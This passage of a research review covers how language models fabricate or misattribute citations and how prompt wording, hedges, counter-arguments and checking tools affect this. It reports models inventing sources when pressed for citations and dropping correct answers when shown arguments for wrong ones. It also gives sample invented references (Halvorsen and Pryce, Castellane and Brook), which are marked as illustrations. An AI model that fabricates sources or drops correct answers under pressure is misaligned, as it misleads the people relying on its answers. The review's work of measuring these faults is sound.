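The paper reports similar declines on two other tests, one of yes-or-no questions and one of multiple-choice questions, but its results don't support this. The leading wordings changed average accuracy on those tests by less than four points in either direction. Leading questions may do the most harm when there is a popular false answer and the model has to write its own reply.

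Adas and colleagues, like Kim and Torr, show that wording can bias an answer towards one side. This makes it plausible that a model asked for support would invent some, but neither group counted invented evidence.

A model may also go along with a false request even when it knows enough to reject it. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked models for medical messages that rested on a false premise, such as that two names for the same drug were two different drugs. The models refused more often when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first. Recalling facts resembles seeking counter-arguments, because it can bring up something that contradicts the request before the model complies. But it can only work if the model has firmly memorised the relevant fact, and models remember little-cited studies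 poorly.

### What an objection does to an answer

There is little direct evidence that writing objections makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners with Counterargument* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on finding logical fallacies with several kinds of prompt. Prompts built around an explanation generally improved its calibration more than those built around a counter-argument. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and spotting fallacies is a very different task from recalling studies.

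More is known about how models respond to disagreement. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave each model an answer from a fictitious adviser, which they described as another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. In some trials the model could see its own first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

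Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. Seeing its earlier answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points, although that answer contained no new information.

The researchers compared these changes with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct adjustment for a piece of evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to

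(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

a drop of 17 points. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma overreacted to opposing advice by a factor of about 2.6 on average. If that factor applied here, its confidence would drop by about 43 points to 37%, and it would switch to the other answer. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the effect that Bayes' rule prescribes.

On a question with two options, advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched answers after such advice unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

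When Gemma could see its own answer, its tendency to stick with that answer partly offset its tendency to overreact to opposing advice. After such advice, its confidence was about nine points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. But the advice gave only an answer and an accuracy figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can tell a good argument from a bad one.

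In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to arguments for wrong answers. They had each of seven models write arguments for the wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments for a wrong option and asked again. They added no social pressure, such as "I think you're mistaken".

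| Model | Dropped a correct answer | Dropped it when told the argument was its own | Refused to write the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 13.1% |

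Even the most stable model changed more than one in six of its correct answers. On average, one-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones. The subject mattered far more than the length. Across the models, an argument overturned 20.9% of correct answers in elementary mathematics, 69.2% in virology and 80.8% in moral disputes. Questions about what the evidence shows are probably more like virology questions than arithmetic ones.

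Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether good arguments correct wrong answers, so their experiment can't show the net effect on accuracy. This kind of challenge can do more harm to a model that starts out more accurate, because the model has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. If a model got 90 of 100 questions right and dropped correct answers at GPT-5.1's rate of 23.4%, it would lose about 21 of them. Even if objections corrected all ten wrong answers, the model would end up with 11 fewer correct answers than it started with.

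These rates probably overstate the harm from an ordinary counter-argument requirement. The prompt presented the argument as reasoning that "supports another choice as correct" and did not mention that the researchers had requested it. A model that has just written an objection on request has more reason to discount it. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and reasoning might have helped the models find the flaws in the argument.

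The original answers that models changed after an objection contained more hedges than the ones they kept, so objections seem more likely to change uncertain answers than firm ones. A reader could therefore treat a changed answer as a sign that the first one was doubtful, unless the model changes nearly all its answers.

### The cost of a second side

Asking a model for evidence against a conclusion gives it more opportunities to invent sources. If one of an answer's three references is fabricated, adding three more for the other side brings the expected number of fabrications to two, even if the model is just as reliable on that side. Naboulsi's experiment showed that requesting citations increases fabrication, and asking for sources on both sides repeats that request.

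The model may well be less reliable when asked for evidence against a conclusion than for evidence supporting it. Some conclusions have a large supporting literature and almost no studies that oppose them. Asking for opposing studies is then like asking about something that doesn't exist, and Naboulsi's models fabricated most often on questions of that kind.

Models seldom report that they have found no objection. GPT-5.1 refused to argue for a wrong answer in only 0.1% of cases, and the average refusal rate across the seven models was 13.2%. Refusals had little to do with whether the model knew the right answer. People behaved differently in a 1980 study by Koriat and colleagues, in which 11 of the 66 volunteers asked for a reason against their answer wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. When a person struggles to think of an objection, that is some evidence that the answer is sound,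 but a model that can always produce a fluent objection doesn't provide this evidence.

Stronger models do not solve this problem and may make it worse. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that had misled the most models. GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these arguments, more than any other model, although it was itself among the hardest to mislead. A model can therefore write equally persuasive objections to a weak thesis and a strong one.

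*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and research agents and found that they often gave one-sided answers to contested questions. Many statements in those answers also lacked support in the sources listed. Requiring counter-arguments addresses the one-sidedness, but an answer can present both sides and still cite sources that don't support its claims about either.

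None of the experiments described here compared the number of fabricated citations with and without a counter-argument requirement, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to expect a reduction. A model can object to a conclusion without checking the references that support it. For example, "typing lets students record more of the lecture" is a fair point against handwriting, but it doesn't help establish whether Halvorsen and Pryce exist. An instruction such as "name the weakest source in this answer and say why" would at least direct the model to its sources, though a closed-book model still couldn't look them up.

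### Five wordings for one question

The student's question about lecture notes shows how much depends on the wording. The answers below are illustrations and assume closed-book use.

A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an objection placed after the conclusion can't change it. Having the conclusion in its context may also lead the model to defend it, if Gemma's behaviour is typical. The student therefore gets the uncorrected answer followed by an objection.

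**Objections before the conclusion.** Here the model can still adjust its verdict:

> The strongest objection is that Urry and colleagues (2021) repeated Mueller and Oppenheimer's experiment and did not find that handwriting improved learning. Handwriting may help, but the evidence is mixed.

Urry and colleagues' replication is real, and the original answer left it out. The requirement works best when, as here, it brings in a relevant study and weakens an overconfident conclusion. But the model may change its answer just as readily in response to a bad objection. Koriat and colleagues found no benefit from this order in people, and a reasoning model may settle on its answer in the chain of thought before it writes either part.

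**Objections from a separate model.** A second model hasn't already committed to the conclusion it is asked to challenge. Models also deferred more to arguments described as their own, and passing the objection back without naming its source avoids this. But in *Who Flips?*, another model's arguments were no more persuasive on average than a model's own, and GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in response to them (15.5%, against 21.3% for its own arguments of the same length).

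Using copies of one model is riskier, because they share gaps and misconceptions. Kim and Torr tested three models, having four copies of each debate for two rounds and then vote. On neutrally worded multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points for all three models. On yes-or-no questions, it rose by 11 points for two models and fell by about 4 for the third. On TruthfulQA, debate also reduced the share of questions that each model got right in all three wordings, from 21% to 0.2% in the worst case.

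Having a judge compare the answer and the objection side by side may help. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and Khashabi in which models often deferred to a counter-argument in conversation, even though they could pick the correct response when they saw both together.

**"Give sources for both sides."** This wording invites the model to fill two lists:

> For: Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014); Halvorsen and Pryce (2019). Against: Urry and colleagues (2021); Castellane and Brook (2020).

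Castellane and Brook is a fabricated citation, like Halvorsen and Pryce, so the answer now has two instead of one. It also looks more trustworthy because the lists are balanced.

**"Give objections, with sources only if verified."** This separates the demand for an argument from the demand for a reference:

> The strongest objection is that students who type can record more of a lecture. I have no verified source for this.

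The model can now object without inventing anything, which makes this wording safer than a demand for sources on both sides. But a closed-book model can't verify any source, so the wording, read literally, also excludes the replication by Urry and colleagues. "Only if you are confident that the work exists and reports this" would allow the replication, but it would also allow Castellane and Brook if the model is wrongly confident. Whichever version the student chooses, the condition has to cover the whole answer. If it applies only to the objections, Halvorsen and Pryce will remain among the evidence in favour.

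## What do readers do with labelled answers?

A label prevents harm only if it changes what a reader does, for example by prompting the student to look up Halvorsen and Pryce before citing them. Several experiments have measured how people respond to hedges and warnings, though most used quiz or medical questions instead of references. Many also used models that are now old, but readers have probably changed less than models have.

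### Judging answers without labels

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, along with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

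The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. Readers can do worse on hard questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. People who saw answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. This reversal is unlikely to be typical, given how the questions were chosen.

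In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues made the models sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and varied the length of the explanations. Readers adjusted their estimates to the wording. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Counter-arguments make answers longer, so they could make an answer more convincing even when it is no more accurate.

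The researchers then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers were better at recognising wrong answers in these trials, but their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Readers who learn that an answer is doubtful may not have a better one. A doubtful reference is less of a problem because they can look it up or leave it out.

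### What a hedge changes

In an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers opened with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong.

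First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without the system did about as well as the best group that had it, at 74.2%. An exploratory analysis shows where the gains came from:

| What participants saw | Correct when the system was right | Correct when the system was wrong |
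|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No system | 77.9% | 64.7% |

A first-person hedge hurt readers by 3.0 points when the system was right and helped them by 8.4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, hedging at random helps more than it hurts only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These rough figures suggest that badly placed hedges can still help readers if the model is unreliable, but will hurt them if it is reliable.

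Hedges also led people to check more. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own internet searches for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. These self-reports may overstate how much people checked. Across the three groups with access to the system, people said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

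In a small pilot study from a 2025 workshop, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with a link to either a supporting source or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source in 70% of trials when the answer included "I'm not sure" and in 30% when it did not. After opening it, they accepted 57.8% of the answers with a supporting source and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. A label should prompt this kind of checking, and the unrelated links closely resemble misattributed citations.

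The study's figures are hard to reconcile, however. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that participants accepted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of unchecked answers with a supporting one, even though people who hadn't opened the source had little way of telling the two apart. The study also had only six participants, so it is at most a hint that hedges encourage checking.

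### Do unlabelled claims look checked?

If a model tags one reference as doubtful, a reader may conclude that it has checked the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this effect with news headlines. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

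The warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small, but the unwanted rise was about a third as large as the intended drop.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put a bold red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the false headlines left unstamped.

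The net result therefore depends on how many false items get a label. Suppose references behaved like these headlines, so that a label lowered acceptance of a fabricated reference by 13.7 points and a missing label raised it by 6.4. If a model labelled 60% of its fabricated references, average acceptance of them would change by

−0.6 × 13.7 + 0.4 × 6.4 = −5.7 points.

If it labelled only 20%, acceptance would rise by 2.4 points and the labels would do more harm than good. The break-even point is about 32%.

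Some of the extra trust is reasonable. In the first experiment, half of all headlines were false but only a third of those without a warning were, so the absence of a warning was some evidence that a headline was true. Likewise, if labels are useful, unlabelled references are less likely than average to be fabricated, even if a quarter of them still are. The extra trust is most dangerous when a model places its labels almost at random, because readers then have little reason to be more confident in the unlabelled references.

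Explaining the system did not prevent the effect. The instructions in the second experiment stated that some unstamped headlines had not been checked, yet 38.3% of participants said afterwards that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Stamping some true headlines "TRUE" did remove the effect. Participants then became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all. A closed-book model can't honestly copy this solution, but software that searches for each reference could.

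Pennycook and colleagues tested only headlines, but the table from Kim and colleagues allows a rough comparison for model answers, which they did not make themselves. People did not accept more of the wrong answers that had no hedge when other answers were hedged, as they should have if the hedges made the rest look checked. On these questions, participants in the impersonal group were correct about as often as people who saw no hedges (32.8% against 33.0%), and those in the first-person group were correct more often (43.6%). This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates are imprecise, and a list of references with tags on only some of them is more like a page of headlines than like separate answers to separate questions.

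### When labels are everywhere

Readers may also stop noticing labels that appear on every sentence. None of these experiments varied the number of labels within an answer, so the evidence for this is indirect.

Even a single label can have little effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. People who saw a label or similar wording expressing high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those shown low confidence.

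Steyvers and colleagues found a much stronger response to confidence wording. One possible reason is that each of their participants saw unsure, somewhat sure and sure answers, while each of Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one kind. If labels work mainly by contrast, labelling everything removes most of their effect, even on readers who are still paying attention. Visibility probably matters too. Pennycook and colleagues suspect many people missed the small "Disputed" warning in their first experiment.

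Readers also disagree about what confidence labels mean. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people took a hedge to mean that the system had trouble answering, but a few thought it was there to avoid liability, which gives them little reason to act on it.

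Frequent hedging can make people less willing to use a system. When half the answers had first-person hedges, participants' willingness to use Kim and colleagues' search engine fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect, but they did less to improve accuracy. Someone who finds the labels tiresome can delete the instruction that produces them.

### Reading arguments for both answers

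Counter-arguments give readers reasons to weigh instead of a warning. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such arguments help people judge a model. The 192 participants answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They first gave their own answer and said how sure they were. Half then read a model-written argument for each option. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of the four.

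People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer to about 74% with the arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who had read the arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, although this finding was exploratory. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

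The group that read both arguments stated less accurate probabilities. Its Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, was 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues think this is because readers do better when they defer to a model that is usually right. Counter-arguments may therefore help readers most where the model is least reliable. However, these readers saw a full argument for each side, while a typical instruction produces only a sentence or two of objections.

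Extra checking doesn't always correct a false impression either. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 similar questions after seeing GPT-4's answer. They became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Giving half of them a list of model-written questions to investigate did not help. Checking that an article exists is much easier than checking a point of contract law, which is a good reason to direct readers' effort towards references.

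### How many labels, and where

These findings support using a few labels, each on a specific reference or claim that the reader can check. If a model rates most of its references as doubtful, labelling them all does not help the reader tell them apart. It would do better to leave out the doubtful ones and state once that it can offer little reliable evidence.

The label should probably come before the reference. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, the hedges that changed people's judgements came at the start of the answer, though neither group compared positions. First-person wording has the best support, and the label should specify what is in doubt. "I'm not sure this study exists" shows a reader what to check, whereas "[Unverified]" could refer to the study, its finding or the whole sentence.

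The unlabelled references need attention too. A note that nobody has checked them is worth including, although the headline experiment suggests that some readers will still assume otherwise. It should stand next to the references, where readers are more likely to see it than in a general disclaimer. For the note-taking question, a closed-book answer might read:

> Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014) found that students who took notes longhand did better on conceptual questions. I recall Halvorsen and Pryce (2019) finding the same in schoolchildren, but I'm not sure that study exists. I haven't looked up either reference.

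The last sentence is there mainly for Mueller and Oppenheimer, the reference without a hedge.

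## How can someone write, test and back up such an instruction?

### A sample instruction

This system instruction is for a model that sometimes has documents or search results and sometimes has neither. Each line appears beside a weaker one on the same subject.

| | Sample instruction | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no minimum number of references. | Support every answer with at least five references. |
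| 2 | You may give no references at all. Leave out any work that probably doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. | Never invent a source. |
| 3 | If a request limits sources by date, journal or number and you know too few that fit, give fewer and say so. | Use only peer-reviewed work from the last five years. |
| 4 | State where each reference came from: the user's documents, a search, or memory. | Tag every sentence [Fact], [Inference] or [Speculation]. |
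| 5 | If you include a work you are unsure of, write "I'm not sure this study exists" before it. Use no other confidence label. | Rate your confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. |
| 6 | Before a conclusion about evidence, give the strongest objection to it. The objection doesn't need a source. | Give sources for both sides of every question. |
| 7 | Follow these rules even if another instruction asks for short answers. | Keep answers short. |

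Lines 1 and 2 have the best support. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated far more when asked for citations, and permission to express doubt greatly reduced fabrication. Telling a model "Never invent a source" gives it no alternative, and a similar ban did not prevent fabrication when Seifi and Seyfi combined it with a quota.

Line 3 is there because Zhao, Tang and Qian found that models meet a date limit by inventing papers with suitable dates. Line 4 is about where each work came from, but the model only has to say whether the work appears in the conversation. A program can check the answer by searching the documents for the title.

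Line 5 allows only one label because Liu and Cohan found that whether a model hedges is more informative than how strongly it hedges. The wording is in the first person because readers did better with it in a study by Kim, Liao and colleagues. Line 6 is meant only to make answers less one-sided, because nobody has shown that counter-arguments reduce fabricated citations. The source is optional because requiring sources on both sides gives the model more chances to invent them. Line 7 is there because Giskard found that asking for brevity made some models more likely to hallucinate.

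Nobody has tested these seven lines together, so anyone who plans to rely on them should test them on their own model with the kinds of questions they ask.

### Setting up the test

The test puts the same questions to the same model under five conditions, or arms:

| Arm | Lines of the sample |
|---|---|
| No instruction | None |
| Labels only | 4 and 5 |
| Permission not to cite | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Counter-arguments only | 6 |
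| All together | 1 to 6 |

Line 7 matters only if another instruction asks for brevity, so the test can leave it out. The steps are as follows:

1. Write questions that ask for evidence but not for a number of references. A third should concern well-known works, a third little-cited ones, and a third should have no real source, such as "What did later studies make of Halvorsen and Pryce's trial?" A question of the last kind needs checking, because a work that sounds invented may exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for each invented title, rejected any partial match, and then rejected titles too close in meaning to a real one.
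2. Fix the questions, the scoring rules and the main comparison before running anything. One rule has to separate errors from fabrications. Naboulsi counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated.
3. Run every question in every arm, each in a new conversation, with the same dated version of the model and the same settings. Keep web search off in all arms or on in all arms.
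4. Extract the references, remove the labels and shuffle the references from all arms together before checking them. Naboulsi's reviewing model became stricter partway through the work, and shuffling spreads a change like that evenly over the arms.
5. Check whether each work exists. For those that do, have a person who doesn't know the arm open the work and judge whether it supports the claim. If there are too many to read, a random sample from each arm will do.
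6. For each arm, count the citations per answer, the share fabricated, the share misattributed, and the shares of fabricated and real references that carry a label.
7. Count the useful answers lost, meaning questions for which the model gave a real, relevant reference without the instruction and none with it. Some answers will change by chance, so run the first arm twice to see how many disappear with no instruction at all.

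A single count can mislead, because citing less, choosing better and labelling affect different counts. Here are invented results for three of the arms:

| | No instruction | Labels only | Permission not to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Share fabricated | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Fabricated references labelled | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Real references labelled | 0% | 20% | 0% |
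| Unlabelled fabricated references per answer | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Unlabelled real references per answer | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.96 |

The labels did not reduce the share of references that were fabricated. But a reader who skips every labelled reference sees as few fabrications as when the model is allowed not to cite, and keeps slightly more real references. A reader who ignores the labels is much better off when the model is allowed not to cite. The choice between these two instructions would therefore depend on whether readers act on the labels.

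### How many answers the test needs

Suppose 40% of answers contain a fabrication without an instruction, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 30%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With 0.35 as the average of the two rates, the number of answers per arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356.

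The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Five arms need 1,780 answers. The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. A fall from 40% to 20% needs about 82 answers per arm, and a fall from 40% to 35% needs about 1,471. Trying a prompt on 20 questions will reveal only a dramatic change.

The calculation assumes independent arms, each with its own questions. Using the same questions in every arm usually reduces the number needed. For example, if an instruction removes the fabrication on 17.5% of questions and introduces one on 7.5%, a paired comparison needs about 194 questions. The tester won't know those percentages in advance, so it is sensible to plan for 356. Asking 36 questions ten times each can't replace 356 different questions, because repeated answers to one question tend to share the same fault.

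Comparing four instructions with one baseline also makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by four, which raises the required sample to about 506 answers per arm. A tester who cares mainly about the full instruction can name that comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

### Checking whether a reference exists

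A checker first splits a reference into title, authors, year and identifier. If there is a DOI, it looks up the DOI and compares the registered title with the cited one. Otherwise it searches for the title in indexes such as Crossref (a registry of DOIs), Semantic Scholar (a search engine for papers) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue). Many checkers score the similarity of two titles by counting the single-character edits that turn one into the other:

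similarity = (1 − edits / length of the longer title) × 100

A 60-character title that differs by six characters scores 90. The checker should then compare the authors, since a matching title may belong to someone else's paper.

A work that is missing from an index may still exist. In Naboulsi's hand-checked sample, results from database lookups alone matched the human labels only 46% of the time, partly because a lookup finds nothing both when a work doesn't exist and when the database doesn't cover it. US court opinions, for instance, are missing from the academic indexes. A checker therefore needs separate verdicts for "searched and not found" and "could not check".

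Careless checking can greatly exaggerate the number of fabricated citations. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after rechecking the same papers and finding 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first audit had read the references from PDF files. Where the space after a DOI had disappeared, the program added the next words to the identifier, which then failed to resolve. It also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. İlter matched 731 of the 939 citations the audit had flagged to real entries in the papers' source files, and none of those was fabricated. The other 208 were apparently stray fragments.

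Zhao, Wang and colleagues used a baseline to guard against such errors. Their estimate for arXiv, 0.39%, is far closer to İlter's second figure than to the first. Testers who take references directly from a model's answers avoid the PDF problem but still face the gaps in the indexes.

The fabrications İlter found were hard to catch. Nine of the 13 combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for Self-Refine, the paper by Madaan and colleagues, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm such a reference. An automatic comparison of titles and authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries. No second person checked İlter's verdicts. Even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the fabrication rate would be only 0.19%.

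*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to the search. The program looks for the closest real publication in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and searches the web if these fail. The model then scores how well the citation matches the record, from 0 to 10. The program correctly classified 88.9% of 792 physics references as exact, slightly wrong or fabricated.

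It was much better at spotting fabrications than small errors. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases a checker finds with how often its verdicts are right, was 98.3 out of 100 for fabricated references and 81.7 for slightly wrong ones. Three models that judged the same references from memory, without search or examples, were right only 55.6% to 70.1% of the time, so asking a model to check its own list from memory is a poor substitute. However, another model had generated the faulty references on request, and all came from physics, which the indexes cover well. Combinations like İlter's may be harder to detect.

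Ready-made tools for checking citations raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 problematic, counting those with wrong details as well as invented works.

| Checker | Problematic references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
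|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. With these error rates in the five-arm test, a true fall in the share fabricated from 40% to 30% would appear as a fall in the share flagged from 69% to 65%. The test could miss a useful instruction even with 356 answers per arm. A person should check everything a tool flags and a random sample of what it passes.

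### Giving the model sources

An instruction can make a closed-book model more cautious, but it can't give the model anything to check its claims against, as retrieval can. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested a writing system that may cite only the papers supplied to it and must leave a marked placeholder where they don't cover a topic. The researchers added pressure by demanding a citation for every subtopic. Under the strict rules, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 produced 168 distinct citations, none of them fabricated. That result is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of about 2%, and the test covered only three writing scenarios.

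The user's request was the same with and without the strict rules, so the result depended on the instruction as well as the documents. Like lines 1 and 2 of the sample, the instruction allowed the model to leave a gap.

Retrieval does much less to ensure that a source supports the claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of law before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. The 2024 preprint defines a hallucination as a response that contains incorrect information or falsely asserts that a source supports a proposition. The figures therefore include misattributed citations and plain legal errors as well as invented cases.

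LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43% for GPT-4. The tests date from May 2024, so these rates are for old versions of the products.

A newer study shows that the problem persists, though it didn't retest those products. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) research systems, each of which paired one of two search methods with GPT-5 or an older model. The systems answered 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim the evidence did not support. Most of these answers had only one such claim.

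The best system overall, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 8.3% of its answers on the civil code and 20.1% on data protection. On 142 new questions from a legal expert, those figures rose to 33.8% and 22.5%. The measurements need some caution because they seem inconsistent. The researchers define contradicted claims as a subset of unsupported ones, but for the same system on the original civil code questions, they report contradicted claims in 16.6% of answers and unsupported claims in only 8.3%.

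*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, so at least half would remain. The studies defined hallucination in different ways, and the reviewers rated only 11 as high quality.

### Is source material worth more than wording?

Clarethium's *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated* (2026) reports an effect of 46 percentage points from source material and 6 from prompt wording. If the same were true for citations, refining an instruction would mostly be a waste of time. But the experiments are one practitioner's work, nobody else has repeated them, and they concern statistics instead of references.

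Clarethium generated the same analysis several times with Gemini and xAI models and counted a number as fabricated if it changed between versions. But in one check, about 46% of the numbers that changed matched real sources. The 46-point and 6-point effects also come from different experiments with different measures, as Clarethium acknowledges, so their ratio means little.

Clarethium's strictest prompt, which demanded evidence and sourcing, produced 10.0 numerical claims per thousand words, against 32.8 with a looser prompt, but a larger share of those claims changed between runs. The benefit came from claiming less, as did much of the effect in Naboulsi's experiment. When the model had source material, the instruction to "use only numbers from the source" left 1.6% of numbers unsourced, compared with 7.7% for an instruction to flag unsourced numbers. This suggests that when documents are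 available, restricting the model to them may work better than asking it to label unsourced numbers.

The five-arm test can answer the question for references if two arms are added, one with documents and no instruction and one with documents and the full instruction. Counting fabricated citations the same way in every arm would make the effects of wording and source material directly comparable.

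### Copying references from a database

A model that finds a paper through search can still make mistakes when it writes out the reference. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested models with web search, only 50.9% of the references were fully correct. They then looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the model revise its reference against the record. This raised the share to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the models called the lookup tool themselves, 11.1% of lookups found nothing.

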